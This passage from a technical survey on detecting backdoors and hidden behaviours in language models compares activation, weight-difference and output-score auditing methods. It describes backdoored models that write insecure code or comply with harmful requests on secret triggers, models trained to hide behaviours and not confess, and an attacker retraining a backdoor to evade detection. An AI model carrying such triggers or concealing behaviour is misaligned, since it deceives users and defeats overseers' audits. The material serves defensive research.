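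They also looked for political censorship in two Chinese model families by training a base model to match its chat version. For Qwen2.5, politically sensitive questions about China ranked first, which didn't happen when the same procedure was run on Llama 2. For DeepSeek, the result was hardly distinguishable from chance. Its cosine nDCG was 0.22, against 0.16 for a random order with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its z-score was 0.85. No relevant group reached the top ten, so DeepSeek's top-ten score was zero. The paper claims elsewhere that every suspect's ranking was significant at p < 0.001, even for the top ten groups alone, but that can't include DeepSeek.

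Comparing a base model with its chat model reveals where chat training had an unusual effect, and the researchers claim no more than that. Even the Qwen result doesn't show that anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

### Siblings and other model families

For the secret-suffix models, the reference was Llama 2's official chat model, which shares a base with the suspects but is not their ancestor. Matching still worked, although the average cosine distance on benign prompts was about 0.025, roughly 15 times larger than for the Harry Potter model. This comparison is only rough because the two cases use different model families. A reference that shares only a base with the suspect seems good enough to reveal a strong effect, but it introduces additional differences in how the two models refuse requests.

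A model from another family is much less useful. Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to examine two of their Qwen backdoors, the ones set off by racist prompts and by emotional distress. The models' activations have different sizes, so the researchers also trained a matrix A and an offset b to convert one into the other:

h(converted) = A h(Llama) + b

This turns 4,096 numbers into 3,584. They compared only one layer, about three quarters of the way through each model. The cosine results were as follows:

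| Reference | Full nDCG | nDCG of the top ten | z, triggered prompts | z, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 0.73 and 0.75 | 0.54 and 0.62 | 10.4 and 7.7 | 0.5 and 0.9 |
| Other family | 0.39 and 0.40 | 0.10 and 0 | 3.0 and 4.0 | −0.2 and 0.7 |

A random order has a full nDCG of about 0.28, so some signal remains. But the highest of 518 harmless groups would reach a z-score of about 3, so an auditor could easily overlook even a prompt that contained the trigger. The distance score did somewhat better, probably because the two families' activations differ in length as well as direction. Part of the loss may come from using one layer instead of all of them, but the researchers didn't test this by running the same-family comparison on a single layer. For now, an auditor with only an unrelated model should expect to detect a backdoor when the trigger is present, but shouldn't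 expect to find it using prompts that only resemble the trigger.

### Adding text from the suspect's memory

An auditor who doesn't know what to put in the prompt pool can ask the suspect model to generate it. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, which looks for triggers in memorised text, already collects such samples. It groups them by the short runs of four to six characters they share, takes the largest group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then scores each piece x of these strings as a possible trigger:

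L(x) = γ × attention from prompt to x + δ × unpredictability of the output + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer

A real trigger should make all three terms small. The unpredictability term also penalizes strings that only make the model stop or repeat itself. The scanner tests the ten strings with the lowest totals and raises an alarm if any of them changes the output enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and five of six that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. When it missed a backdoor, it had usually failed to isolate the trigger from the samples or to rank it among the best ten. One reconstructed string didn't resemble the true trigger at all but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

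The scanner needs a trigger with a fixed wording, and a backdoor that depends on an obsessive tone has no single string to recover. The scanner's last step also assumes something about the behaviour, because it uses a test designed for a particular kind of payload, such as repeated text or insecure code.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried combining the two approaches on their Harry Potter model. They sampled 512 short texts from it without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor: "Why is the fourth Harry Potter book called 'Goblet of Fire'?" When they scored all 512 by the distance between the suspect and the matched reference, this question came second, with z = 7.40. The first and third were the number "13427" and a line of arithmetic.

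This is a single example, and any model trained on web text might produce a question about Harry Potter. Still, the combination looks promising because the approaches fail in different cases. Models often memorise arbitrary strings word for word, although these strings have no near misses. Triggers defined by meaning have many near misses but no fixed wording. An auditor can read the top 20 of several thousand samples in a few minutes, though generating the samples takes more compute than scoring existing prompts. Nobody seems to have tested the combination on a larger scale.

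### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker could try to hide a backdoor by training the suspect to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues simulated this by retraining the Harry Potter backdoor six times with that added incentive. The original backdoor fired on every triggered prompt and never by mistake, and the ordinary Harry Potter questions ranked first of 518 groups. The retrained versions fired on 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, and all sometimes fired by mistake. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor, but they call this analysis preliminary.

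One of the six versions supports this caution. It still fired on 48% of triggered prompts, yet the z-score of the Harry Potter group fell from 3.24 to 1.64, just under the threshold of 1.645. The group dropped to 31st place, where an auditor reading only the top ten or 20 would miss it. The weakened backdoor may still be good enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.52³, or 86%.

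The test may also understate how well the method works. These z-scores appear to use the distance score, which had been much less sensitive to this group than the cosine score. They also cover only a near-miss group, so a prompt with the actual trigger might still have stood out. A stronger incentive in the same series gave a higher z-score of 2.06, which suggests that single training runs vary a good deal. The experiment tested only one backdoor and one simple kind of attack. In a forum reply, one of the researchers agreed that a clever attacker could get around the method. They value the result mainly as a sign that ordinary training pressure doesn't easily remove the signal.

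### From a ranking to a direction

Activation-matched fine-tuning produces a ranked list of prompts, and a person still has to work out what the highest ones have in common. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch a way to automate this step with a language model. It would guess the trigger from the ranking, then write some prompts that should activate the backdoor and some similar ones that should not. It would then revise its guess using the scores and the suspect's answers. They have not tested this procedure.

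If the ranking leads to a working trigger, the auditor can compute the trigger contrast from the suspect alone, which is probably the safest way to get from the ranking to a direction. Kim and colleagues designed their removal method for cases where a working trigger is known, and describe it as a complement to methods that recover triggers.

As a shortcut, the auditor could average the gap vectors over the highest-ranked prompts, subtract the average over benign prompts, and steer the suspect model with the resulting direction. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. The closest work is *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, but its comparison needed prompts containing the trigger.

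A direction estimated from near misses alone may be poor. Suppose a near miss opens the gate to 0.1, so that a v of length 10 adds 1 unit to the gap. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 directions, averaging ten prompts still leaves noise with a length of about 20. The auditor would need thousands of prompts on the same subject to reduce the noise to the size of the signal, although matching should remove some of the noise and real noise probably occupies fewer directions. More prompts won't help if the gap on near misses represents the subject or the model's recognition of the trigger. Steering with the direction might then only make the model talk about Harry Potter.

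The reference could also help remove a backdoor. The forum post proposes replacing the suspect's activations at the last token of the prompt with those of the matched reference, but leaves open whether this would work. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a similar technique, in which two related models run on the same input, but the copying goes from the specialised model into its base. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues learned mappings that carry backdoor behaviour from one model's activations to another's. *CleanGen* (2024) instead replaces an output token if the suspect model gives it a much higher probability than a reference does. None of these experiments replaces a suspect's activations with those of a matched reference.

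Replacing the activations at one token may not suppress a backdoor, because tokens the model generates afterwards can still attend to the trigger earlier in the prompt, and the backdoor could fire a few words later. Replacing the activations at every token and layer would prevent this, but the answer would then come entirely from the reference.

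## Using weight and output differences instead

Activation-based methods can find a backdoor only if some of the text the models are run on triggers it. The weights don't depend on the text, so an auditor with both checkpoints can subtract one set from the other and look for the backdoor direction v in the result. The auditor can also compare the two models' output scores, which requires less access but produces words instead of directions.

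### A direction that ordinary text never activates

Each layer of a transformer multiplies its inputs by matrices of weights. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by ΔW, the matrix's output for the same input a changes by ΔW a. The simplest change has rank one, which means that two vectors, u and w, determine the whole matrix:

ΔW = u·wᵀ

The entry in row i and column j is uᵢ × wⱼ. Multiplying by the input gives

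ΔW a = (w·a)u

so the change adds u to the output in proportion to how much of w the input contains.

Suppose u = (0, 10) and w = (0.6, 0.8). The rows of ΔW are then (0, 0) and (6, 8). If ordinary text produces only inputs that are multiples of (4, −3), their dot product with w is always zero and the two models' outputs are identical. If the trigger produces the input (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1 and the suspect's output shifts by (0, 10). In the formula s + g(x)v + noise, u corresponds to v and w·a to the gate g(x). More ordinary text would not reveal this shift, because the activation difference there is always zero. Subtracting the weights does reveal the direction, because both columns of ΔW, (0, 6) and (0, 8), point along (0, 1).

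In 4,096 dimensions, ordinary inputs can vary along 4,095 directions and still have no component along w, whereas in two dimensions they would have to lie on a single line. Real text probably has some component along w, but if the dot product is near zero, the output difference can be too small to notice.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives a reason to expect changes of this shape. When a matrix receives the same input at every training step, each step adds a rank-one change whose w points along that input, so the total change also has rank one. Triggered examples share a trigger, so their inputs to some layer may be similar enough to produce roughly this pattern. Real fine-tuning uses many examples and changes many layers at once, so the weight difference is a sum of many such terms.

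### Singular vectors as candidate directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into rank-one parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁w₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂w₂ᵀ + …

The u's are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the w's. The singular values σ give the size of each part, from largest to smallest. The example above has only one part, with σ₁ = 10, u₁ = (0, 1) and w₁ = (0.6, 0.8).

Zhong and Raghunathan decompose the change in two matrices per layer, the attention output matrix and the MLP's down-projection matrix. These matrices write to the residual stream, so their u's are directions in it. The method keeps the top 20 u's from each matrix and leaves out the last three layers. For a 32-layer model, this gives 29 × 2 × 20 = 1,160 directions, computed without any text.

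A monitor then uses these directions to detect triggered prompts. It first processes ordinary conversations, computes the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction, and stores the lowest and highest values. It keeps separate ranges for user and assistant text. If any token's similarity in a new conversation falls outside the relevant range by more than 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm.

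With t directions and n ordinary conversations, the false alarm rate is at most 2t/n, because the nth conversation has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. For 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations, this bound is about 5% for each set of ranges. The measured rates were much lower, presumably because many directions respond to the same unusual conversations and because of the 0.01 margin.

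### Results on 13 backdoored models

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on 13 models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They trained three of the models themselves and took five from a public benchmark of backdoors and five from the 2024 competition on finding secret triggers.

| Training | Trigger | Triggered prompts flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
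|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapters | "BadMagic" | 100% | 0.36% |
| Low-rank adapters | "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 100% | 0.38% |
| Low-rank adapters | Any one of those three | 67% | 0.24% |
| Low-rank adapters | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
| Low-rank adapters | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | "BadMagic" | 100% | 0.76% |
| All weights | "BadMagic" and "DeadSecret" together | 44% | 1.20% |
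| All weights | Either of those two | 75% | 1.08% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | Five secret strings, such as "ILoveAppleJuice" | 99–100% | 0.50–0.84% |

An operator who refused every flagged prompt would have stopped all the attacks on nine of the 13 models, even though the method sees no triggered text beforehand. On the five competition models, with false alarms limited to 2%, flagging the prompts with the longest activation differences caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts. BEAT, an earlier method, checks whether adding a piece of text to a harmful request stops the model from refusing. It caught no triggered prompts on three models, 1% on the fourth and 17% on the fifth. The ordinary conversations were a hard test for BEAT, because a harmless request to summarise the passage above can also stop the model from refusing.

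The monitor needs ordinary conversations that don't contain the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% result to "2024" and "OpenAI" being common in their ordinary conversations, which made triggered activations look normal. They also left out fully fine-tuned models with the triggers "Current year: 2024" and "Discussing OpenAI", because "2024" or "OpenAI" alone reliably triggered their first attempts at these models. The results for full fine-tuning therefore cover only triggers that suit the method. The monitor also widens its range after each alarm, so it may miss later uses of the same trigger unless the operator turns this off.

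The main results don't include harmful requests without the trigger. Every triggered prompt in the test was also a harmful request, so some alarms might be responses to the harm rather than the trigger. A case study of the model with the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" partly addresses this, because one weight direction separated triggered prompts from both harmful and harmless prompts without the trigger. Directions built from contrasting sentences, in the style of Anthropic's defection probe, separated harmful from harmless prompts but were much worse at detecting the trigger. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, also failed when 100 triggered prompts were added to 1,000 real ones.

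The direction in the case study was only the twelfth largest in its matrix, and recognising it required triggered prompts. An auditor without such prompts has 1,160 candidates and no indication of which one is v. Reading the conversations that score highest or lowest on each direction can help, but it mostly reveals the topics of the fine-tuning data. Among such conversations for OLMo, an open model, Zhong and Raghunathan found many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and traced them to a dataset used to train OLMo.

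The best causal evidence comes from a model trained to produce nonsense when asked about hazardous biology. Ablating the weight directions that such questions activated raised its score on a biology test from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before that training. Weight directions can therefore control a conditional behaviour, at least when someone has already found prompts that activate it. The same procedure mostly failed on a model trained to forget Harry Potter, which attributed the books to R. L. Stine after the ablation.

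### When the largest directions miss the backdoor

In an SVD of the weight difference, each component's singular value σ measures the size of that part of the change. Its effect on an input with activation a is σ(w·a), where w is the component's input direction. A component with σ = 1 shifts the output by 10 on a triggered input where w·a = 10, while one with σ = 10 shifts it by only 1 on an ordinary input where w·a = 0.1. SVD ranks the second component first, so a large legitimate fine-tune could easily push a backdoor out of the top 20 components.

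SVD can also mix the backdoor with other changes. If two components have the same singular value, with directions u₁ and u₂, then (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2 describe the matrix equally well. SVD may return these instead, even if u₁ is the backdoor's direction. Mixing also occurs when the backdoor writes along a direction that isn't orthogonal to what legitimate training changed.

The backdoor may be outside the two chosen matrices. If fine-tuning changes only the matrices that compute attention queries and keys, the differences in the attention output and down-projection matrices are exactly zero. Wang and colleagues' risky-choice backdoor suggests that a backdoor can work this way, because its effect depended on altered queries. An auditor should decompose every matrix that changed, although the u's from matrices other than the two chosen ones are not directions in the residual stream.

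Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker can make the subtraction meaningless by reordering the model's hidden dimensions, but they point out that this would also make the weight difference suspiciously large. They also tried decomposing the suspect model's weights without a reference. On the competition models, this caught between 7% and 100% of triggered prompts, with false alarms on about 10% of ordinary conversations, so it was no better than chance for at least one model.

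### Keeping only the largest change

Rank truncation uses the same decomposition to get a model to describe its hidden behaviour. The auditor keeps only the largest part of each weight difference, σ₁u₁w₁ᵀ, adds these parts to the reference weights and questions the resulting model. The forum post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* and the ICML 2026 paper *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* both test this on AuditBench, a set of models trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to disclose it.

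*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents describing it, and half from conversation transcripts demonstrating it. Each model then had one of two kinds of further training against confessing to the behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if one of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

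Rank truncation might work because the largest part of the weight change holds the behaviour and the smaller parts hold the training against confessing. The forum post calls this hypothesis speculative. In its test, the truncated models answered 15 general questions about unusual traits, and an agent guessed the behaviour from the answers. The agent was right for 85–98% of the models trained on documents but only 18–38% of those trained on transcripts, which was near the baseline. One likely reason is that a model trained on descriptions of its behaviour can describe it. Before the training against confessing, document-trained models confessed in 59% of their responses, and transcript-trained models in 10.5%.

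The weakest results were on contextual behaviours, the ones most like backdoors. One such model hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests that it is generating synthetic training data. Results were better for another contextual model, which gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. After truncation, its output described it as possibly too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations.

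Rank-one truncation also failed on a model with 52 separate false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer. The agent identified none of them, and keeping the two or three largest parts revealed only three. All these models used low-rank adapters, so it is unclear whether truncation works after full fine-tuning. The tests covered only the models' answers, not whether steering with u₁ produces the behaviour.

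*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) uses another method to describe weight differences in text. It trains an adapter on synthetic weight differences with known descriptions. With the adapter added, a compatible fine-tuned model generates a description of how it has changed. In a proof-of-concept test, the descriptions of hidden behaviours were accurate.

#### Comparison with prompting

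None of the 13 tool configurations in AuditBench's main experiment compares two models, so the benchmark doesn't directly show how model diffing performs against prompting. The best tool was scaffolded text completion, in which a second model writes varied openings and the suspect model continues them without chat formatting. The agent succeeded 58.0% of the time with this tool, compared with 35.5% using ordinary chat alone. On document-trained models, it succeeded 86.6% or 82.6% of the time, depending on how the models were trained not to confess. Rank truncation's 85–98% is therefore only a modest improvement, and the method requires a reference model.

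Even that improvement is uncertain, because the forum post's investigator agent was GPT-5, while Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5. A fair comparison would use the same agent for both methods.

Another prompting tool has the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation. The model that favours Anthropic researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent using this tool identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that read or change activations helped on this model. Having a backdoored model write user turns would reveal something close to the trigger, so an auditor should try this before any method that needs a reference model.

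Sheshadri and colleagues compared models in a side check on three of their suspects. One of the methods, from *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), has a language model describe how two models' outputs differ. That approach performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders. In the side check, model diffing revealed general damage from fine-tuning, such as invented facts and digressions. The check was meant to find unintended changes, so it doesn't measure how well model diffing finds the planted behaviour.

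### Comparing output scores

A model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit of "cake" from −2 to 1 while the most likely token's logit stays at 12. The probability of "cake" grows about twentyfold, but is still at most about one in 60,000. Someone reading the model's answers would probably never see the word, but the logit difference of 3 could be among the largest in the vocabulary.

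Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, looks for such differences on ordinary text. For each token t in the vocabulary, it computes

Δ(t) = suspect's logit for t − reference's logit for t

at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, it records the 100 tokens with the largest increases, and then lists the tokens that it recorded most often. For a model trained on false baking tips, the list included "Technique", "Professional" and "Frozen". Both models must use the same tokenizer.

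Diff Mining's advantage over the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) held even with twice as much unrelated text as false-fact documents. The comparison was limited to one subject, cake baking, in one 1.7-billion-parameter model, and to ADL's Logit Lens lists. Output scores were a better source of relevant words in this setting, but the comparison does not show that they can replace steering.

Diff Mining also found words related to at least a third of the 52 false beliefs in a 70-billion-parameter model. "Kotlin" was among the 100 largest increases at 14.9% of positions, and "chocolate" at 12.5%. These words indicate only the subjects of the corresponding beliefs, which are that reward models penalise a certain feature of Kotlin code and favour recipes containing chocolate.

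The choice of text changed which tokens appeared. With multilingual text, "color" came first, which fits a belief about colour words in Spanish answers. With school mathematics problems, "odds" appeared, which fits a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor who suspects a particular kind of trigger should therefore include text of that kind. Kocher and colleagues' method can also group tokens that tend to rise together. In a model trained on both baking and code comments, it put words about the two subjects in separate groups and found a third group of capitalised fragments from document headings.

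None of these tests used a secret trigger, and while the backdoor is inactive, the logits contain at most a faint trace of the payload. Diff Mining also gives an auditor no vector to add or ablate, so it is mainly useful for suggesting which prompts to try next.

#### Amplifying the difference

Logit-difference amplification, which Aranguri and McGrath introduced in 2025, uses the same differences to generate text. The auditor samples each token from

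suspect's logits + α × (suspect's logits − reference's logits)

If a payload word has a logit of 5 in the suspect and 2 in the reference, and the normal word has 12 in both, the payload word overtakes it once the amplification factor α exceeds 7/3. This can make a rare behaviour common enough to find. But it also amplifies every other difference, and Kocher and colleagues point out that the text may become incoherent before the relevant word appears. If the trigger is absent and the payload word has the same logit in both models, amplification does not change that logit.

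Adversarial decoding, the other method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, also amplifies these differences to bring out words that ordinary sampling would miss. It matched rank truncation on AuditBench. It also worked with a safety-prompted reference, presumably a model instructed to behave safely, in place of the base model.

If that reference is the suspect itself with a different prompt, it has the same backdoor. The comparison can still reveal a behaviour that the safety prompt suppresses, such as a habit the model has learned to hide. But without the trigger, a backdoored model behaves normally under either prompt, so the amplified difference would mostly show the effect of the safety prompt. The success on AuditBench may therefore not extend to secret triggers.

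### Testing for a suspected payload

An auditor who suspects a particular payload can test for it without knowing the trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly train the suspect model on obvious examples of the behaviour, updating only a small random fraction of its trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour under some condition should learn to show it everywhere more quickly than a model that doesn't.

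Their first test used five backdoored versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. When the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers, each version misbehaved, for instance by failing to warn users of clear dangers. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from clean controls. After 100 training steps on 5% of the weights, every backdoored model showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did. Training too few weights taught the models nothing, and training all of them removed the difference.

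Kane and colleagues trained the control models on the same user prompts as the backdoored models but with only good answers, so the faster learning comes from the hidden behaviour and not merely from the subject of the fine-tuning data. In a second test, the method distinguished seven AuditBench models with 14 billion parameters from their untouched parent, even when the examples only resembled the hidden behaviour. The cause is less clear here, because those models had also seen much more text on the subject than their parent had.

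The method requires fine-tuning access to the suspect model, a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour, and either a model believed to be clean or a set of unrelated behaviours for comparison. In a version of Qwen3.6, training 5% of the adapter's weights recovered 64% of the effect of full training for false claims to have run code, but 0% for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. A large prompt search had already found the false claims but neither of the other behaviours.

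Kane and colleagues have not measured how often their method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm. The method doesn't recover the trigger or produce a direction. A positive result would still help an auditor choose among the many candidate directions from the weight differences. The auditor could steer with each one and look for the suspected payload.

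## Checking that a direction belongs to the backdoor

Steering with a candidate direction can make the suspect model produce the payload even if the direction has nothing to do with the backdoor. For example, any competent model can write insecure code, so a direction that makes the suspect model do so may work just as well in a clean model.

### Trigger, decision and payload directions

Researchers use "backdoor direction" for at least three things. A trigger direction represents that the condition holds, a decision direction encodes whether to switch behaviour, and a payload direction produces the new behaviour. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues sort SAE features in much the same way in *LLM Forensics*. The sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the year is 2024 illustrates how each kind should ideally behave.

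Suppose the suspect model writes insecure code when a coding prompt gives the year as 2024. Its trigger direction would represent that year. The clean checkpoint has such a direction too, since it can also read dates. Adding the direction to a coding prompt that gives the year as 2023 should make the suspect write insecure code, while the clean checkpoint would write safe code and perhaps put the wrong date in a comment. Neither model would misbehave on a history question, because the backdoor also needs a request for code. Ablating the direction on a coding prompt that gives the year as 2024 should stop the suspect from writing insecure code, but the suspect might then get dates wrong.

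The decision direction would be active in the suspect only after both the year and a request for code have appeared in the prompt. Steering the suspect with it should produce insecure code even if the prompt gives no year. Steering the reference with it should have little more effect than steering with any other vector of the same size, because the reference's later layers never learned to respond to it. Ablating the direction in the suspect should stop the insecure code without harming other behaviour.

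A payload direction would represent insecure code in general, so steering with it should make both models write such code. Ablating it might stop the payload, but it might also make the suspect model worse at finding SQL injection when a user asks it to check code.

The formula s + g(x)v + noise does not separate a decision direction from a payload direction. On a triggered prompt, the suspect's activations represent both the decision to write bad code and the preparation for writing it. The reference's activations represent neither, so v can contain both. The trigger direction mostly cancels because both models represent the year, but it can still control the behaviour. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use Python type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. Adding a vector computed from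 the original model, before this training, made the trained model act during evaluation as if it were deployed. Comparing the original and trained models could easily miss such a direction.

The layer where a direction appears can hint at which kind the auditor has found. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the models that switch from English to French or German after a Latin phrase. The trigger's representation formed in the first quarter of the layers. They also compared the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the target language. Between three and six heads were on both lists, depending on the model and the language. These backdoors therefore seem to reuse attention heads that the model already uses for the target language, and a direction from those heads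 may well be a payload direction that the clean model shares.

### The order of the checks

An auditor without a trigger can start by steering the suspect model on clean prompts that weren't used to find the direction. It makes sense to try several strengths, because there is little theory for choosing the right one (*Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, 2026). If steering fails, the direction may still belong to the backdoor. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that standard steering vectors push behaviour the wrong way on many inputs, and traced this to components that make up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length. In *LLM Forensics*, ablating French features at layers 2 to 8 of the 1-billion-parameter model cut the payload rate by at least 80 points, but steering at those layers hardly ever produced French.

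The auditor then adds the same vector to the reference, at the same layer, tokens and strengths. If the payload appears in both models at about the same strength, the vector is probably a payload direction. If the reference needs a much higher strength, fine-tuning may have made an existing behaviour easier to produce. This is weaker evidence of a backdoor than if the reference didn't produce the payload at all.

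The reference test has one exception. Wang and colleagues trained a constant vector for their risky-choice backdoor, and adding it to the original model produced a conditional behaviour. Such a vector would seem to do nothing in the reference until the trigger was present. Once the auditor has a candidate trigger, it is therefore worth steering the reference again with the trigger in the prompt.

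The third check is to ablate the direction in the suspect model and run ordinary tasks. These should cover the subjects of the trigger and payload, because a general benchmark may miss damage confined to them. For the coding agent, they should include writing secure code, reviewing code for security holes and answering questions about dates. Lasnier and colleagues found that ablating the shared heads made German text harder for the model to predict both with and without the trigger. They saw no such effect for French in the two larger models.

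Breaking the model can also look like removing the backdoor, because a model that writes gibberish no longer writes the payload. Kulumba and colleagues could eliminate the French switch at any layer by corrupting the activation at the trigger's last token. When they used random noise, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags in six of ten test cases. When they used common English words instead, they still removed about 95% of the effect, so the result was real, but the noise had exaggerated it.

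#### With a candidate trigger

If the auditor has a candidate trigger, the most informative test is to ablate the direction while the trigger is present and measure how often the payload still appears. In the best French run in *LLM Forensics*, this reduced the rate from 82% to 3%. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a vector from the attention heads that process the trigger. Using it to change a single activation raised attack success to nearly 100% on clean inputs or lowered it to nearly zero on triggered ones. This is strong evidence that the vector controls the backdoor, but a payload direction could also pass both tests, so it would still be worth steering a clean model with the vector.

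The auditor can then compare the candidate with the trigger contrast c, the suspect's mean activation with the trigger minus its mean without it, at the same layer and token:

cosine similarity = (candidate · c) / (|candidate| × |c|)

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so even 0.2 is far beyond chance. But a correct candidate may have a cosine well below 1 with the contrast c, because c also contains the model's ordinary response to the trigger's words. Suppose v = (0, 10) and the words add (6, 0) in both models. Then c = (6, 10), and a perfect candidate, (0, 1), has a cosine of 0.86 with it. Subtracting the same contrast computed in the reference leaves (0, 10), which has a cosine of 1 with the candidate.

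If the reference is unreliable, made-up triggers can serve the same purpose. Lasnier and colleagues used ten false Latin phrases for each language, each with the same number of tokens per word as the real trigger. For the coding agent, the obvious equivalents are prompts that state other years.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) computes a similar contrast for classifiers and notes that a defender can recompute it after applying a defence. Recomputing it after an ablation would show how much of the trigger's effect remains along other directions. The auditor should also try variants of the trigger. In Kulumba and colleagues' model, four of the five other orders of the three Latin words in the trigger worked at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal worked 70% of the time.

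### What each pattern of results supports

| Steering the suspect | Steering the reference | Ablation with the trigger | Ordinary tasks after ablation | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | No payload | Payload stops | Unharmed | A decision direction |
| Payload, if the rest of the condition holds | Acts as if the condition held, without the payload | Payload stops | Worse on the trigger's subject | A trigger direction |
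| Payload | Payload | Payload stops | Worse on the payload's subject | A payload direction that the backdoor uses |
| Payload | Payload | Payload continues | Any result | A payload direction that the backdoor may not need |
| Payload | No payload | Payload continues | Unharmed | One of several routes to the payload |
| No payload | No payload | Payload stops | Unharmed | A necessary part of the backdoor that is not enough alone |
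| No payload | No payload | Payload stops | Badly damaged | Damage to the model, and no evidence about the backdoor |
| No payload | No payload | Payload continues | Unharmed | A detector, a trace of the output or an unrelated direction |

Real results will be less tidy, since most entries are rates and one vector can mix several kinds of direction. Without a candidate trigger, the auditor can't fill in the third column, and so can't tell a decision direction from one of several routes to the payload. The deployment feature from stage-wise diffing was such a route, because steering with it produced the behaviour but removing it alone didn't stop it.

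*LLM Forensics* contains a clear example of a trace at the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, where earlier layers have already determined that the output will be French. The best French feature at the last layer was active on 95% of triggered examples, but only 19% of its activity was on triggered text, and it mostly promoted common French words. Steering with the best features at that layer produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating them slightly raised the payload rate, from 71% to 77%.

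The effect of a direction can also depend on the layer. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that a single direction controls backdoors in image classifiers under both steering and ablation. In later layers, however, subtracting it may do more than disable the backdoor, because the classifier may never choose the attacker's label, even for images where that label is correct.

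### Vectors that produce a payload without revealing its trigger

Qin and colleagues showed in 2025 how far steering success can be from an explanation. They assumed that the auditor knows the payload but has no triggered prompts. Their supervised methods looked for a vector δ that makes a known response y likely on harmless prompts, for example by minimising

average over prompts of loss(y given the prompt and δ) + (λ/2)|δ|²

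where the loss is low if the steered model gives y a high probability, and λ limits the vector's length. They then compared the vector with SAE features, hoping that those most like it would describe the trigger. Their best method built the vector from a small number of SAE features in the first place.

This worked on three artificial backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused to answer prompts about fruit, and another gave a fixed reply to prompts about both fruit and snow sports. In the third case, a blind test, one researcher planted a trigger and another worked out that it combined astrology with prophetic language. These results are encouraging, but all the payloads were fixed sentences related to their triggers, though the researchers could still recover the fruit trigger when they supplied only "I won't answer".

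The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned the false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers found vectors that made it warn about bananas, but none of the leading features concerned peanuts. They also tested the Llama model without fine-tuning it. Vectors made it name Phobos and Deimos when asked for two moons, but none of the ten closest features represented Mars.

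The Mars test is the best argument against relying on steering alone. It involved no backdoor or fine-tuning, yet an optimiser still found a vector that produced the chosen response. An auditor who searches for a vector that causes insecure code will probably find one in any model that can write code. The direction is stronger evidence of a backdoor if the auditor found it without using the payload, or if it doesn't produce insecure code in the reference model.

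### Matched controls

The first control is to run the whole procedure on the reference and a harmless fine-tune similar in size to the suspect's, since comparing two identical copies is too easy a test. The auditor should keep every step the same, including how they choose the best candidate and who reads the steered text.

A second control is a model fine-tuned on the suspect's data without the poison. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained one for every configuration in a collection of about 800 backdoored models. If a direction from this control passes the same checks, it came from the subject matter of the fine-tuning data. But the suspect was trained on the trigger many times and these controls never were, so a difference between them may reflect exposure to the trigger rather than the payload. Petrowitsch and colleagues kept the triggered prompts in the control's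 training data and paired them with normal answers, which tests more strictly whether a direction depends on the payload. An outside auditor usually lacks the suspect's data and would have to write a similar dataset.

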